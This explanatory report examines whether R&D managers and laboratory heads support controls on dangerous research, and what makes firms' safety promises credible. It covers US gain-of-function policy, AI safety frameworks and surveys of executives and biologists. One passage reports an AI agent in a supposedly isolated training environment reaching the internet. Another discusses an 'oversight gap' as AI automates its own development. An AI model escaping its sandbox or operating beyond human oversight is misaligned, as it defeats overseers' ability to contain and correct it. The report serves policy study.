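# Research managers and dangerous research: do they support stronger controls, and what makes a firm's safety promises credible?

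## What counts as dangerous research, a control and a credible commitment?

Research and development (R&D) is the organised work by which firms, universities and governments produce new knowledge and turn it into products and processes. A small part of it could harm people far from where it is done. For example, a virologist may make a germ spread more easily, or a company may train an AI system that its own staff cannot supervise. Governments have written rules for some of this work, and professions and companies have written others for themselves. All of these rules depend on people inside the organisation, who know what a project involves long before an inspector does. It therefore matters whether research managers favour tighter rules, and whether staff and outsiders have good reason to believe a firm's promises to be careful.

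### Dangerous research in biology and in AI

Dangerous research is research whose conduct, results or products could cause large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. The usual biological example is work that makes a pathogen more transmissible, which is one kind of gain-of-function research. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin published experiments in which altered bird-flu viruses passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters of such work hope to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. But a laboratory worker could carry the altered virus home, and someone who wants to cause harm could copy the published method. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes the customary distinction between biosafety, which concerns accidents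 in legitimate research, and biosecurity, which concerns the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquisition or release of harmful agents.

American policy defines the idea more exactly. The executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), issued in May, defined dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, kept the seven outcomes with small changes and set a two-part test. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of the outcomes, and it must also be capable of seriously damaging society, for example by causing a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health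 system. The order covered only research that seeks or achieves an outcome, so the policy extends the definition to unintended risks.

The policy puts a project in a separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, if experts in the field would expect it to produce one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood". Federal agencies may fund potential projects after outside review, but they may not fund dangerous ones. Funding can therefore depend on one scientist's estimate of a probability. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law-firm summary, advises institutions to have a defensible procedure for telling the two categories apart.

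An older, overlapping term, dual-use research of concern, covers life-science research that could readily be misapplied to threaten public health, agriculture or security. The July 2026 policy replaced the American rules built on that term, which had relied mainly on lists of agents and experiments. Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of these experiments, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report of 2004, and he counts the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments among those now prohibited. Other specialists dispute where the line falls, so anyone who uses the word "dangerous" in a survey question is already taking a side. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious-disease and biosafety experts argue that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for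 the next outbreak.

In AI, the corresponding example is training a model that can help build its successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A model may only suggest hypotheses, or teams of models may do nearly all of the work. Better models could then make still better models, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

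Chan, Padarath and colleagues attribute much of the danger to an "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and decisions per hour for people to check. The company may also employ fewer people, and those who remain may no longer know the systems well enough to spot mistakes. Thomas Cao of Tufts University warns, in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, that engineers can become "rubber stamps". But automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and can do some of the checking themselves. Which effect will be larger is still an open empirical question, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose their metrics because so little data exists.

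Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that such companies warn of self-improving AI while working to build it. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity objects that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice in the field and that fear of it could produce bad policy. The employee does condemn letting AI direct the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. This distinction seems a fair correction to imprecise talk about self-improving AI, but it leaves the manager of an AI laboratory with a hard judgement, because a team can move from the accepted practice to the condemned one by delegating a few tasks at a time.

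### The R&D manager and the people nearby

An R&D manager allocates a firm's people, money and time to research projects and answers for their results. At a vaccine company, for example, the R&D manager decides whether a group gets two more virologists and another year. The international occupation standard, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *Research and Development Managers*, lists planning the research programme, specifying its goals and budget, and leading its staff.

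A research manager has two duties that can conflict. West Herts College's *Research and development managers* describes a job in which the same person agrees performance objectives with the business side and monitors research standards. Superiors judge the manager on output, but the manager also carries out the rules that slow it down.

Other people involved in research have a different relationship to rules than R&D managers do. A bench researcher runs the experiments and often sees a hazard before anyone else, but rarely decides whether the project continues. A principal investigator is a scientist who heads an academic or government laboratory, manages its grants and staff, and usually chooses its research questions. He or she depends more on funders and peers than on a product line. A safety officer checks procedures, trains people and may be able to stop work, but has no product to deliver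 and no say over the research budget. The chief executive answers to the board and investors, and makes the public promises that R&D managers must fit into their schedules.

Job titles do not distinguish between these people. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Specialization 1223.2.2 Research Manager* covers universities as well as companies, and describes research managers as supporting the executive staff and possibly doing research themselves. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1115 Research and Development Managers* (2026), a consultation draft, refers to "organisations" in general. Under the American policy of July 2026, a principal investigator is any senior or key person who seeks or receives federal research money, and "research institutions" include corporations, so a company scientist with a federal grant qualifies. A survey of "research leaders" may therefore mix people with very different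 powers, and its result means little unless we know who answered.

### Controls, from lightest to strictest

A control is any rule or procedure that can delay, change or stop a research project, from disclosure duties to bans.

| Control | What it asks of an R&D manager |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell a funder, a regulator or the public what the project is and what hazards it carries. |
| Internal review | Submit the plan to a committee inside the organisation and change it if the committee objects. |
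| Outside audit | Open records, staff and premises to assessors whom the firm does not direct. |
| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | Fix in advance the result that obliges the team to add protection or stop, then look for it honestly. |
| Licensing | Get official permission before starting, and accept that the authority can withdraw it. |
| Pause | Halt work under way until a date or a condition, while costs continue and rivals may not halt. |
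| Ban | Give up the line of work. |

The order is a rough one. A disclosure duty with heavy paperwork can cost a small laboratory more than a lenient licence would.

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 combines most of these controls. Before applying for federal money, a principal investigator must judge whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the investigator and an internal review body of at least five members, none with a conflict of interest, write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the grant, a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work outside the prohibited category follow. An "independent third-party" body then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. Federal agencies set up that body and officials sit on it, so it is independent of the laboratory but hardly of the government. If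 there is any sign after work begins that it may meet the prohibited definition, the investigator must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours.

Licensing falls under other law. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the policy leaves in force, requires laboratories to register before they may hold listed pathogens and toxins. The 2025 executive order directed agencies to pause federally funded dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the July policy as the first explicit ban on such research.

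That prohibition applies only to federally funded research. A company that takes federal life-science funds must also assess and report its privately funded work. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, so for many R&D managers the strictest control in American biology is advisory. Refusing may still count against the company in later bids for federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that stopping all such work in the United States would still need further legislation.

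AI companies' controls rest largely on self-regulation, rules that a firm, profession or industry writes and enforces for itself. The main instrument is the safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement in November 2026. A red line is a threshold fixed in advance whose crossing should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, whereas a framework's threshold may require only extra safeguards. Companies sometimes take stronger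 measures voluntarily. Cybernews reports that OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after an agent in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet in September.

### Promises that others can believe

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because they would notice a breach, and because breaking the promise would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. The written attestation in the July 2026 policy meets the second condition better than the first. A laboratory that makes a false statement can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. According to Mondaq, it may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain its money through false statements. Detection is weaker because the review body may audit up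 to 25% of the statements that declare a project harmless, but does not have to reach that share.

A company that announces it would halt a dangerous project faces no automatic penalty if it goes ahead anyway, and outsiders can rarely see what happens inside. One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within the company with nearly the same access as an employee and judges its safety practices independently. Employees can see for themselves what happens to colleagues who ask for a delay. From this they form the safety climate, their shared view of how much safety really counts when it conflicts with output or speed.

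### Endorsing, accepting and complying

"Support" for controls can mean endorsement, acceptance or compliance. Managers endorse a control when they say they favour it for the field as a whole. They accept it when they agree that it should apply to their own projects in the form on offer. They comply when they follow it even though doing so means losing time, money or priority over a rival.

People can endorse stronger controls without accepting a particular policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the U.S. policy's vague wording would muddle the rules on which studies the government will support. Someone can also endorse outside review while sincerely believing that their own work is too safe to need it.

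Compliance is harder to observe than attitudes. A laboratory head who is unsure whether a project falls under the policy can declare that it does not, and skip the committee, the mitigation plan and a review of perhaps three months. Attitude questions don't reveal how often people do this. Many people also complain about a rule but follow it fully. How people act when compliance is burdensome is better evidence, though outside events can make it harder to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, American institutions had prepared for a new dual-use policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the White House ordered its revision or replacement on 5 May. Institutions that had spent money preparing may reasonably wait longer next time, and an observer could mistake their caution for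 resistance.

### What attitude surveys can and cannot establish

Few studies specifically sample R&D managers. There is no public register of them, so survey researchers tend to draw names from published papers, society memberships or conference lists, which over-represent academics. Companies may also discourage staff from answering questions about sensitive projects.

Low response rates make survey results more uncertain than readers usually suppose. If 1,000 managers receive a questionnaire, 100 return it and 80 of those favour licensing, support among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the other 900 might all oppose it or all favour it. If 600 had answered in the same proportions, the range would be 48% to 88%. The usual margin of error does not cover this uncertainty, because it measures only the variation from random selection, and these respondents chose whether to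 reply. People who already worry about a hazard are more likely to spend twenty minutes on a form about it, and so are people who are angry about regulation, but the two groups may not balance each other.

A manager who ticks "strongly agree" beside outside audit also loses no budget and misses no deadline by doing so, and may simply know which answer sounds responsible. A survey could come closer to measuring acceptance by asking whether managers would favour the audit if it delayed their current project by six months and their main competitor were exempt, but their replies would still be predictions about their own behaviour. Only records of what managers did, such as projects halted, hazards reported and deadlines missed for the sake of a test, are direct evidence of compliance, and firms seldom publish them.

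## Has anyone asked managers in industry directly?

Researchers have studied thousands of managers to learn how firms use AI. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, ran an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers to test whether middle managers delay its adoption. Fewer studies ask managers about rules, and they seldom single out people who run research that could cause a disaster. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary businesses that use AI and from companies that handle nanomaterials, whose tiny particles may behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance.

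### What R&D leaders put first

The Innovation Research Interchange, an American association of companies and laboratories, has surveyed R&D and innovation leaders since 1984. Its respondents are probably the closest there is to a regular sample of R&D managers. *2026 R&D Trends Forecast* (Mehlman, 2026) is based on replies from 43 organisations, 36 of them members of the association. Two thirds had revenues above $1 billion, and 93% had their headquarters in the United States. The largest group came from materials, chemicals and gases, where research can injure people, so these respondents would have had views on safety.

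They had little chance to say it in the questionnaire, whose 26 questions dealt mainly with budgets, hiring, partnerships and new technologies. Of the 41 organisations that described how they measure R&D success, 88% chose revenue growth, 80% the number of new products, 61% the return on investment from new products and services, and 59% patents. None of the fifteen measures listed concerned accidents or hazards. Six organisations wrote in their own measure, but Mehlman found that these closely paraphrased the listed ones. Some respondents named balancing high-risk and high-reward projects as a challenge, but "risk" there means the chance that a project fails.

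Respondents did mention regulation, as a source of uncertainty. Just over half (51%) put adapting to changes in markets, supply chains or regulation among their three main challenges for 2026. They rated regulatory uncertainty and the rise of AI tools as the two most important trends for their innovation strategy. When Mehlman asked them to describe the greatest technological challenge facing their industry, 21% of those who answered mentioned regulation. These answers are consistent with wanting fewer rules, but also with wanting strict rules that rarely change.

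An earlier version of the survey had an open question about new laws and regulations likely to affect the respondent's R&D organisation. Mehlman dropped it this time to shorten the questionnaire. Even that question asked managers to predict how rules would affect their own organisation, not to judge whether the rules were good.

The survey is weak evidence about whether R&D leaders care about safety, because companies often assign safety to a separate department and the association designed the survey to forecast spending. The list of success measures is still informative, because a manager whose firm judges success by revenue and new products has a reason to protect the schedule, whatever he or she thinks about safety.

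### Managers who worry about AI and oppose regulating it

The most useful evidence on managers' opinions of regulation comes from Weisstanner and van Kersbergen's *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), which surveyed managers in Danish firms about AI's effect on the workplace and the policies they would favour in response. These included regulation of AI, "social investment" in education and upskilling, and compensation. An experiment in the survey tested whether information about AI's economic consequences and its regulation changed managers' views.

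Firms that perceived risks from AI were more likely to support regulation and social investment. Firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose regulation, but also more likely to express concern about AI. They preferred social investment to compensation. The information partly increased concern but did not significantly change policy preferences.

Concern seems to go with support for regulation in the first of these findings and with opposition in the second. Both can be true if experience with AI affects managers in two ways. A firm that uses AI heavily sees more of its faults, which would make its managers more favourable to rules. But the firm would also have to change more of its systems to comply, which gives them a reason to oppose regulation. If the second effect is larger, the managers end up worried and opposed. Experienced firms may also trust themselves to deal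 with the faults they have noticed, and regard regulation as a clumsy substitute.

These explanations have different practical consequences. A manager who opposes a rule because of its cost might accept a cheaper version, or one that binds competitors equally, while a manager who trusts the firm's own safeguards would need evidence that they fail. The Danish pattern does not show which kind of manager is more common, because firms did not gain AI experience at random, and those that adopted AI early may already have been less friendly to regulation.

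The experiment is better evidence about cause, since the researchers controlled the information. It counts against the idea that managers would back regulation if someone explained the consequences of AI to them. But a short text in a questionnaire gives managers little information, and the lack of a statistically significant result may also mean that the sample was too small to detect a modest change. Weisstanner and van Kersbergen were also studying the social and economic effects of AI at work, so a manager who feared for the jobs of the firm's clerks would count as perceiving a risk.

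An experiment with more than a thousand managers in the United States found a larger effect of information, though on different outcomes. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly presented the managers with different proposed regulations. Information about regulation led managers to attach more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and made them less inclined to adopt AI. They intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training employees to use AI and on buying AI software.

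Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that they measured the importance managers gave to ethical issues and their intention to adopt AI. The results therefore show how managers expect to react to rules, not whether they want them. Supporters of regulation can point out that even the prospect of it makes managers take safety more seriously, while opponents can point to the lost adoption. The opponents' argument has some weight for ordinary business software, but with dangerous research a slower pace may be what the regulator wants.

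Another American survey covered 885 executives and middle managers at for-profit companies. According to Architecture and Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*, Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland found both concern and support among them regarding the adoption and governance of AI. The Danish results would lead one to expect such a mixture.

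### Do corporate leaders want more oversight of AI?

Just Capital (2025), an American organisation that promotes responsible business, began a regular survey in autumn 2025 to compare the views of the public, institutional investors and corporate leaders on AI. In January 2026 it added a question about how much oversight AI should face relative to social media, which had developed with rather little. According to Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 78% of corporate leaders said AI should face more than social media.

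Of the 103 corporate leaders, 84 were at chief executive level or just below, and 19 were board members or senior executives. All took part in strategic decisions about introducing AI at organisations with at least 500 employees. Just Capital found them through Gerson Lehrman Group, which connects clients with expert consultants, so they had put themselves forward to give opinions. Heads of R&D may be among them, but Just Capital does not separate them from the rest.

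| Answers in January 2026 | Corporate leaders (103) | Investors (100) | Public (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should face more oversight than social media | 78% | 79% | 59% |
| AI will be a net positive for society within five years | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about AI safety and security | 52% | 50% | 47% |
| Companies should spend more than 5% of AI investment on safety | 30% | 49% | 59% |
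| Companies should pay local taxes without special breaks | 53% | 75% | 78% |

The public column leaves out adults who neither use AI nor are interested in it, about 28% of the population. The 5% excludes investment in infrastructure such as data centres.

The question about oversight is easy to agree with. An executive who wants one modest disclosure duty and one who wants a licensing system could both say that AI needs more oversight than social media had. Just Capital suggests that leaders may want clear rules and a level playing field, which is plausible, but the survey did not ask them to choose between particular rules. Even if Just Capital had drawn the 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight points either way.

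Corporate leaders were slightly more worried about safety than the public but only half as likely to want a large safety budget. They may know better what safety work costs, or they may be reluctant to pay for it. Their answers about other obligations suggest that reluctance plays some part. Only 53% thought companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, against 78% of the public. By contrast, 74% agreed that companies should pay the full electricity costs of new AI infrastructure, about the same as investors and the public, but most executives work for companies that would never receive that bill. Taxes are a different matter from safety, though, and executives may have sincere reasons to defend tax incentives.

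Just Capital intended to repeat the question about oversight, but its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) contains no new figure, so the 78% rests on replies collected over four days in January. Opinions on related questions have changed quickly since then. The share of investors with high concern about safety and security rose from 50% in January to 62% in April. Just Capital connects this rise with several alarming events, including Anthropic's announcement of a model it considered too dangerous to release. Of the 105 corporate leaders surveyed in April, 54% thought that up to 5% of AI investment was an appropriate share for safety, compared with 66% in January.

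Published policies offer a rough check on what companies do. In August 2026 Just Capital looked at what 1,002 of the largest American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclose about nine AI-related matters. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 498 disclosed nothing on any of the nine. Only 10% had published a policy or principles that explicitly address preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14% mentioned human oversight. The most common disclosure, made by 26%, was that the board oversees AI. For 119 companies this was the only disclosure, and an outsider can learn very little from it about what would happen to a risky project. Only Salesforce disclosed something on all nine.

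The 10% and the 78% are not fair grounds for calling executives hypocrites, because the respondents may work for other companies, and a company can have a policy without publishing it. An executive could also reasonably want disclosure to be compulsory for everyone but decline to go first. Still, if executives want more oversight, publishing a harm policy is one of the easiest steps their companies can take, and few large companies have done it.

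### Nanomaterial companies and the risks they did not measure

Earlier surveys asked managers at nanomaterial companies about hazards in their own buildings. In the 2000s, companies were already putting engineered nanomaterials into products while toxicologists were still unsure how to assess them. Researchers from the Swiss institutions Empa and ETH Zurich sent a written questionnaire to 135 companies in Germany and Switzerland, and 40 replied. Nanowerk's *Majority of nanotechnology companies do not perform any form of risk assessment* (2008) reported that most of the 40 did no risk assessment.

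The respondents had reasons for this. EDF, the American environmental organisation, notes that most believed there was very little potential for exposure or release at any stage in the life of their materials. Most also considered their safety measures adequate and their assessment procedures sufficient for nanomaterials. Only four of the companies had any data on exposure or release, so the others were confident without having measured it. They may still have been right, since a powder bound into a solid plastic doesn't easily escape.

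EDF's figure of 65% would mean that 26 of the 40 companies that responded had not assessed their risks. Another 95 companies did not respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% of all 135, if every one of those 95 did assess its risks, to 90%, if none did. Companies with poor procedures had an obvious reason not to answer the questionnaire, so the true share is perhaps more likely to be above 65% than below it.

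Conti, Harthorn and colleagues (2008) surveyed nanomaterial firms and laboratories internationally about their safety programmes, protective equipment, exposure monitoring, waste and beliefs about risk. Many participants did not believe that nanomaterials pose special risks, yet many organisations reported safety programmes specific to nanomaterials. Something other than the respondents' own worry must have supported at least some of these programmes, perhaps requests from the company's safety department, insurers or customers. The survey relied on what participants reported, and a programme that exists on paper may not change much in the laboratory.

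UCSB Bren School's *Nano Survey* (2010) describes a project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on industry leaders' views of nanomaterial hazards. The project team expected those views to "profoundly influence" what companies voluntarily do to protect workers, consumers and the environment. The German and Swiss companies partly fit this common assumption, since their managers saw little danger and mostly did not assess it. The connection was looser among the participants whom Conti and colleagues surveyed. A manager's stated concern is therefore a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory, and an investigator who wants to know that should ask for exposure measurements.

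Interviews could show how managers reason when a hazard is uncertain. *Risk Perceptions and Safety Cultures in the Handling of Nanomaterials* (Kirkegaard, Kines and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with occupational safety and health managers at six companies and six academic institutions. The researchers sorted the managers' statements by topic, such as understanding of risk and compliance, and placed them on a five-step scale of how mature the safety culture was. Safety managers can describe compliance, but their answers cannot show whether R&D managers at the same organisation would accept a delay.

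### From ordinary companies to dangerous research

The executives in the AI surveys answered mainly as users of the technology. The chief executive of a retailer that forecasts demand with another company's software, for example, can favour strict oversight of AI and lose nothing if a regulator forbids a hazardous training run at a frontier AI company. Such executives probably support controls more than the managers whose projects the regulator would stop.

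The Danish result is a shaky basis for inferring that opposition grows as one gets closer to the technology and is strongest among those who build it. Developers have more to lose from regulation than users do, but they may also know of dangers that users have never encountered, and they may fear careless competitors more than inspectors. Figures from Danish firms can't show which consideration outweighs the others in a company that trains frontier models or alters pathogens.

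The nanomaterial surveys come closer, because the respondents had the hazard on their own premises. But the harm was mostly exposure of workers, consumers and the environment, which a company can measure and reduce as it learns. If an engineered pathogen escapes even once, there may be no chance to learn. Trusting untested safeguards, as the German and Swiss companies did, would be far more dangerous with such a pathogen. It is unknown whether biotechnology or AI companies do the same, and 40 companies in the 2000s are weak evidence for any general claim.

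A larger sample of the same kind would not help much, because few firms do research that could cause a catastrophe. In a survey of 43 organisations, one such firm would make up about 2% of the answers. Researchers would have to seek out the managers of these firms by name, for example through laboratories registered to hold listed pathogens or companies that publish AI safety frameworks. The group is so small that interviewing everyone who agrees might be more useful than calculating percentages.

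## What do heads of biology laboratories say about oversight?

Biologists have answered surveys about controls on their work since at least 2007, and some handle the pathogens that regulators fear most. Their answers are therefore more relevant to dangerous research than those of executives who buy AI software. But most respondents worked at universities, and the surveys usually included students, staff scientists or safety officers as well as laboratory heads.

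### What American life scientists supported in 2007

In August 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, e-mailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of the society's life scientists. It covered "dual use" research, which the two organizations described as work with a beneficial purpose that someone could misapply for bioterrorism. By October, 1,570 people (15.7%) had completed it, and nearly 400 more had answered part of it. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, most respondents were mid-career academics, and almost all had conducted or managed research.

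| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Principal investigators should make the first evaluation of their research | 87% |
| Scientific societies should have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Scientists should formally assure their institution that they assess their work | 67% |
| Grant applicants should attest that they have considered dual use | 60% |
| Institutions should provide mandatory training | 55% |
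| Access to specific agents or toxins needs greater restrictions | 47% |
| Researchers who do dual-use work should need certification | 42% |
| Institutions should review dual-use grant proposals before submission | 41% |
| Dual-use research needs greater federal oversight | 26% |
| Findings with dual-use potential need restrictions on publication | 21% |

Support was high for controls that let scientists judge their own work, and lower when someone else could overrule them. The declaration on grant applications only partly fits this pattern, because a funder would require it but the applicant would still make the judgement. The question also mentioned no penalty for a wrong declaration.

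Only 26% of respondents supported federal oversight, but opponents were not a majority either, with 46% disagreeing and 27% neutral. The committee that oversaw the survey thought some respondents might have equated "oversight" with mandatory regulation. In their comments, opponents argued that federal control would hold back research needed against new diseases and bioterrorism. Others wanted scientists to act first, and one warned that if they didn't and something went wrong, the government would force rules on them.

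Few respondents knew much about the self-governance they favoured. Two thirds did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code that covered dual-use research. Of those who thought they knew, 85 named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members. Support for codes among scientists who have never looked for one does not show that a code would affect their work.

More impressively, 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question (15%) reported altering their own research because of dual-use concerns, although no rule obliged them to. The most common change was to limit conversations about the work, but 69 people had decided against a particular project and 58 against seeking funds for one. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps. The committee was disturbed, however,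 that a few respondents expressed suspicion of foreign scientists.

The survey also allows a rare comparison between industry and university scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry scientists averaged 2.8 and academics 2.7 on support for greater federal oversight, according to the National Academies. Industry scientists were somewhat more likely to have changed their research (19% against 12%). However, only about 200 industry scientists answered, and they were not necessarily managers. Scientists who considered their own work dual-use were slightly less favourable to federal oversight than the rest, averaging 2.5 against 2.7.

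The committee refused to generalise from any of these figures, even to other AAAS members. Only about 24,000 of the society's 65,000 life scientists had supplied e-mail addresses. The National Academies explain that the society had also separated names from replies to protect anonymity, so nobody could check whether those who answered differed from those who did not. There are signs that they did. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the American control list, while the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists could legally be working with them at the time. Some of the gap may come from people who had used these agents before registration became compulsory, or who did not know exactly what was on the list.

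### Researchers who were already under regulation

A survey of biodefence researchers at about the same time seemed to find the opposite. Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, wanted to test the suggestion that such researchers simply do not want regulation. In 2007 and 2008 she e-mailed 509 principal investigators and co-investigators with biodefence funding, and 198 (39%) replied. *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton, 2009) reports that 93.4% said the government should regulate select agents.

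The results differ partly because the questions did. Sutton asked whether there should be regulation of listed agents at all, whereas the AAAS members considered whether dual-use research in general needed more federal oversight than it had. A scientist could accept regulation and still oppose more of it. A laboratory can also check a list to see which vials the law covers, but "dual use" had no such boundary, and several AAAS respondents complained that nobody could define it.

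The two groups also had different experience. The AAAS sample ranged from medicine and neuroscience to ecology and botany, and most of its members had never handled a select agent. Sutton's respondents had government money for biodefence work and were already subject to registration, inventories and background checks. They had borne much of the burden of regulation, and may have valued the public trust that came with it. However, familiarity with rules did not make scientists want more of them in the AAAS survey, where people who had worked with select agents were slightly less favourable to greater federal oversight than people who had not.

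Large majorities of Sutton's respondents wanted more specific training requirements, including 88.4% for work at the various biosafety levels (the graded standards for containing microbes) and 76.3% for regulatory compliance. The regulations required only "appropriate" training, so each institution had to guess what an inspector would accept. About 41% preferred clear regulatory guidance to the government's general biosafety manual. Almost a quarter thought the inventory requirement was not useful at all. Microbes multiply, so a count of vials cannot show whether someone has taken a sample.

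Many also feared breaking a rule by accident. On a five-point scale, 64% rated their worry about inadvertent violations that would harm their careers at 3 or higher, while 84% rated their worry about injury or death at work at 3 or lower. Sutton takes this as a sign that researchers feared the programme more than the germs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a 3 counts as high concern in the first figure and low concern in the second. Still, 59% said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions, and Sutton's centre opened one in 2008.

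A scientist can reduce that fear by giving up the regulated material. The microbiologists Casadevall and Imperiale had heard that laboratories destroyed collections of microbes after the select agent rules came in. They sent out a questionnaire and confirmed at least 13 cases (*Destruction of Microbial Collections*, 2010), though this count doesn't show how common the destruction was. A regulator might count some of these cases as successes, since fewer laboratories then held dangerous strains, but destroying a strain may also mean that nobody can study it again.

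### Managers in national laboratories

Few of these surveys identify managers separately, but one from the U.S. Department of Energy's national laboratories, which employ biologists on security-related projects, does. For *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008) invited scientists, managers and biosafety committee members to take a web survey. They sent 202 e-mails, of which 173 arrived, and obtained 47 usable replies. Programme and project managers made up 19% of the respondents and laboratory managers 10%, or about 14 people together. The respondents were unusually well informed because the invitation, which recipients could forward, went largely to people who had attended training on dual-use research.

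The result resembled the AAAS survey's, with 28% believing that more federal oversight would reduce the threat to national security. The questions differed, though, because these respondents were judging whether a measure would work, and a person might support a weak measure or resent an effective one. Respondents split almost evenly on tighter access to dangerous agents, with 45% expecting it to reduce the threat and 43% not. They split in nearly the same way on having a biosafety committee review grant proposals. Two thirds thought licensing laboratory equipment would not help.

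The disagreement over access did not follow people's roles, as managers and scientists were each divided among themselves. With so few respondents, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the groups. But the result does not support the idea that research managers as a group resist controls that bench scientists would accept. Burkbank's team also held three focus groups with scientists, managers and biosafety committee members, and published those findings separately.

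### A code of conduct meets its readers

Swiss scientists who had actual codes to consider did not show the 82% support for codes found in the American survey. After the bird-flu experiments of 2012, the Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code on the misuse of biology with the people it would apply to. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes the three discussion sessions and one panel that followed. The 46 participants included 28 senior scientists, 12 postdoctoral researchers or graduate students, and two scientists from outside academia.

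Participants saw a compilation drawn from eight existing codes and guidance documents, and most doubted that such a code would be useful. Many disliked its restrictive and negative tone. Some wanted a statement of values instead, and others wanted more concrete rules, though they conceded these would be hard to write for every kind of life scientist. Many also asked how anyone would enforce the code. Most questioned national biosecurity regulations too, because they thought judging the risks takes expert knowledge. The Academy abandoned the code and published an information brochure.

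These scientists accepted that they owed society more than the law required, so indifference was not the main obstacle. They thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that criminals can find dangerous microbes in nature or in hospitals and have little need for advanced laboratory methods. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but weaker for governments with secret weapons programmes, which worried some participants.

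The contrast with the AAAS survey may be partly due to nationality or group discussion. A simpler possible explanation is that people answering a questionnaire about codes in general can each imagine a sensible one, while people reading a draft have to consider particular duties. One of the eight documents, for example, included a duty to refrain from research with disproportionate risks even when it is legal. An institution that wants to know whether its scientists will accept a rule should therefore show them the text.

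### Responsibility in general and the risks of one's own work

Scientists are more likely to see dual-use problems in their field than in their own laboratory. In the AAAS survey, 82 respondents said their current research fell into one of seven categories of experiment that a federal advisory board had marked for special review, such as making an agent more transmissible. Of these respondents, 30% did not consider their research dual-use. They were not necessarily wrong, because the board did not assume that every experiment in these categories would be a concern. But a rule that begins with investigators judging their own work could miss problems they don't recognise.

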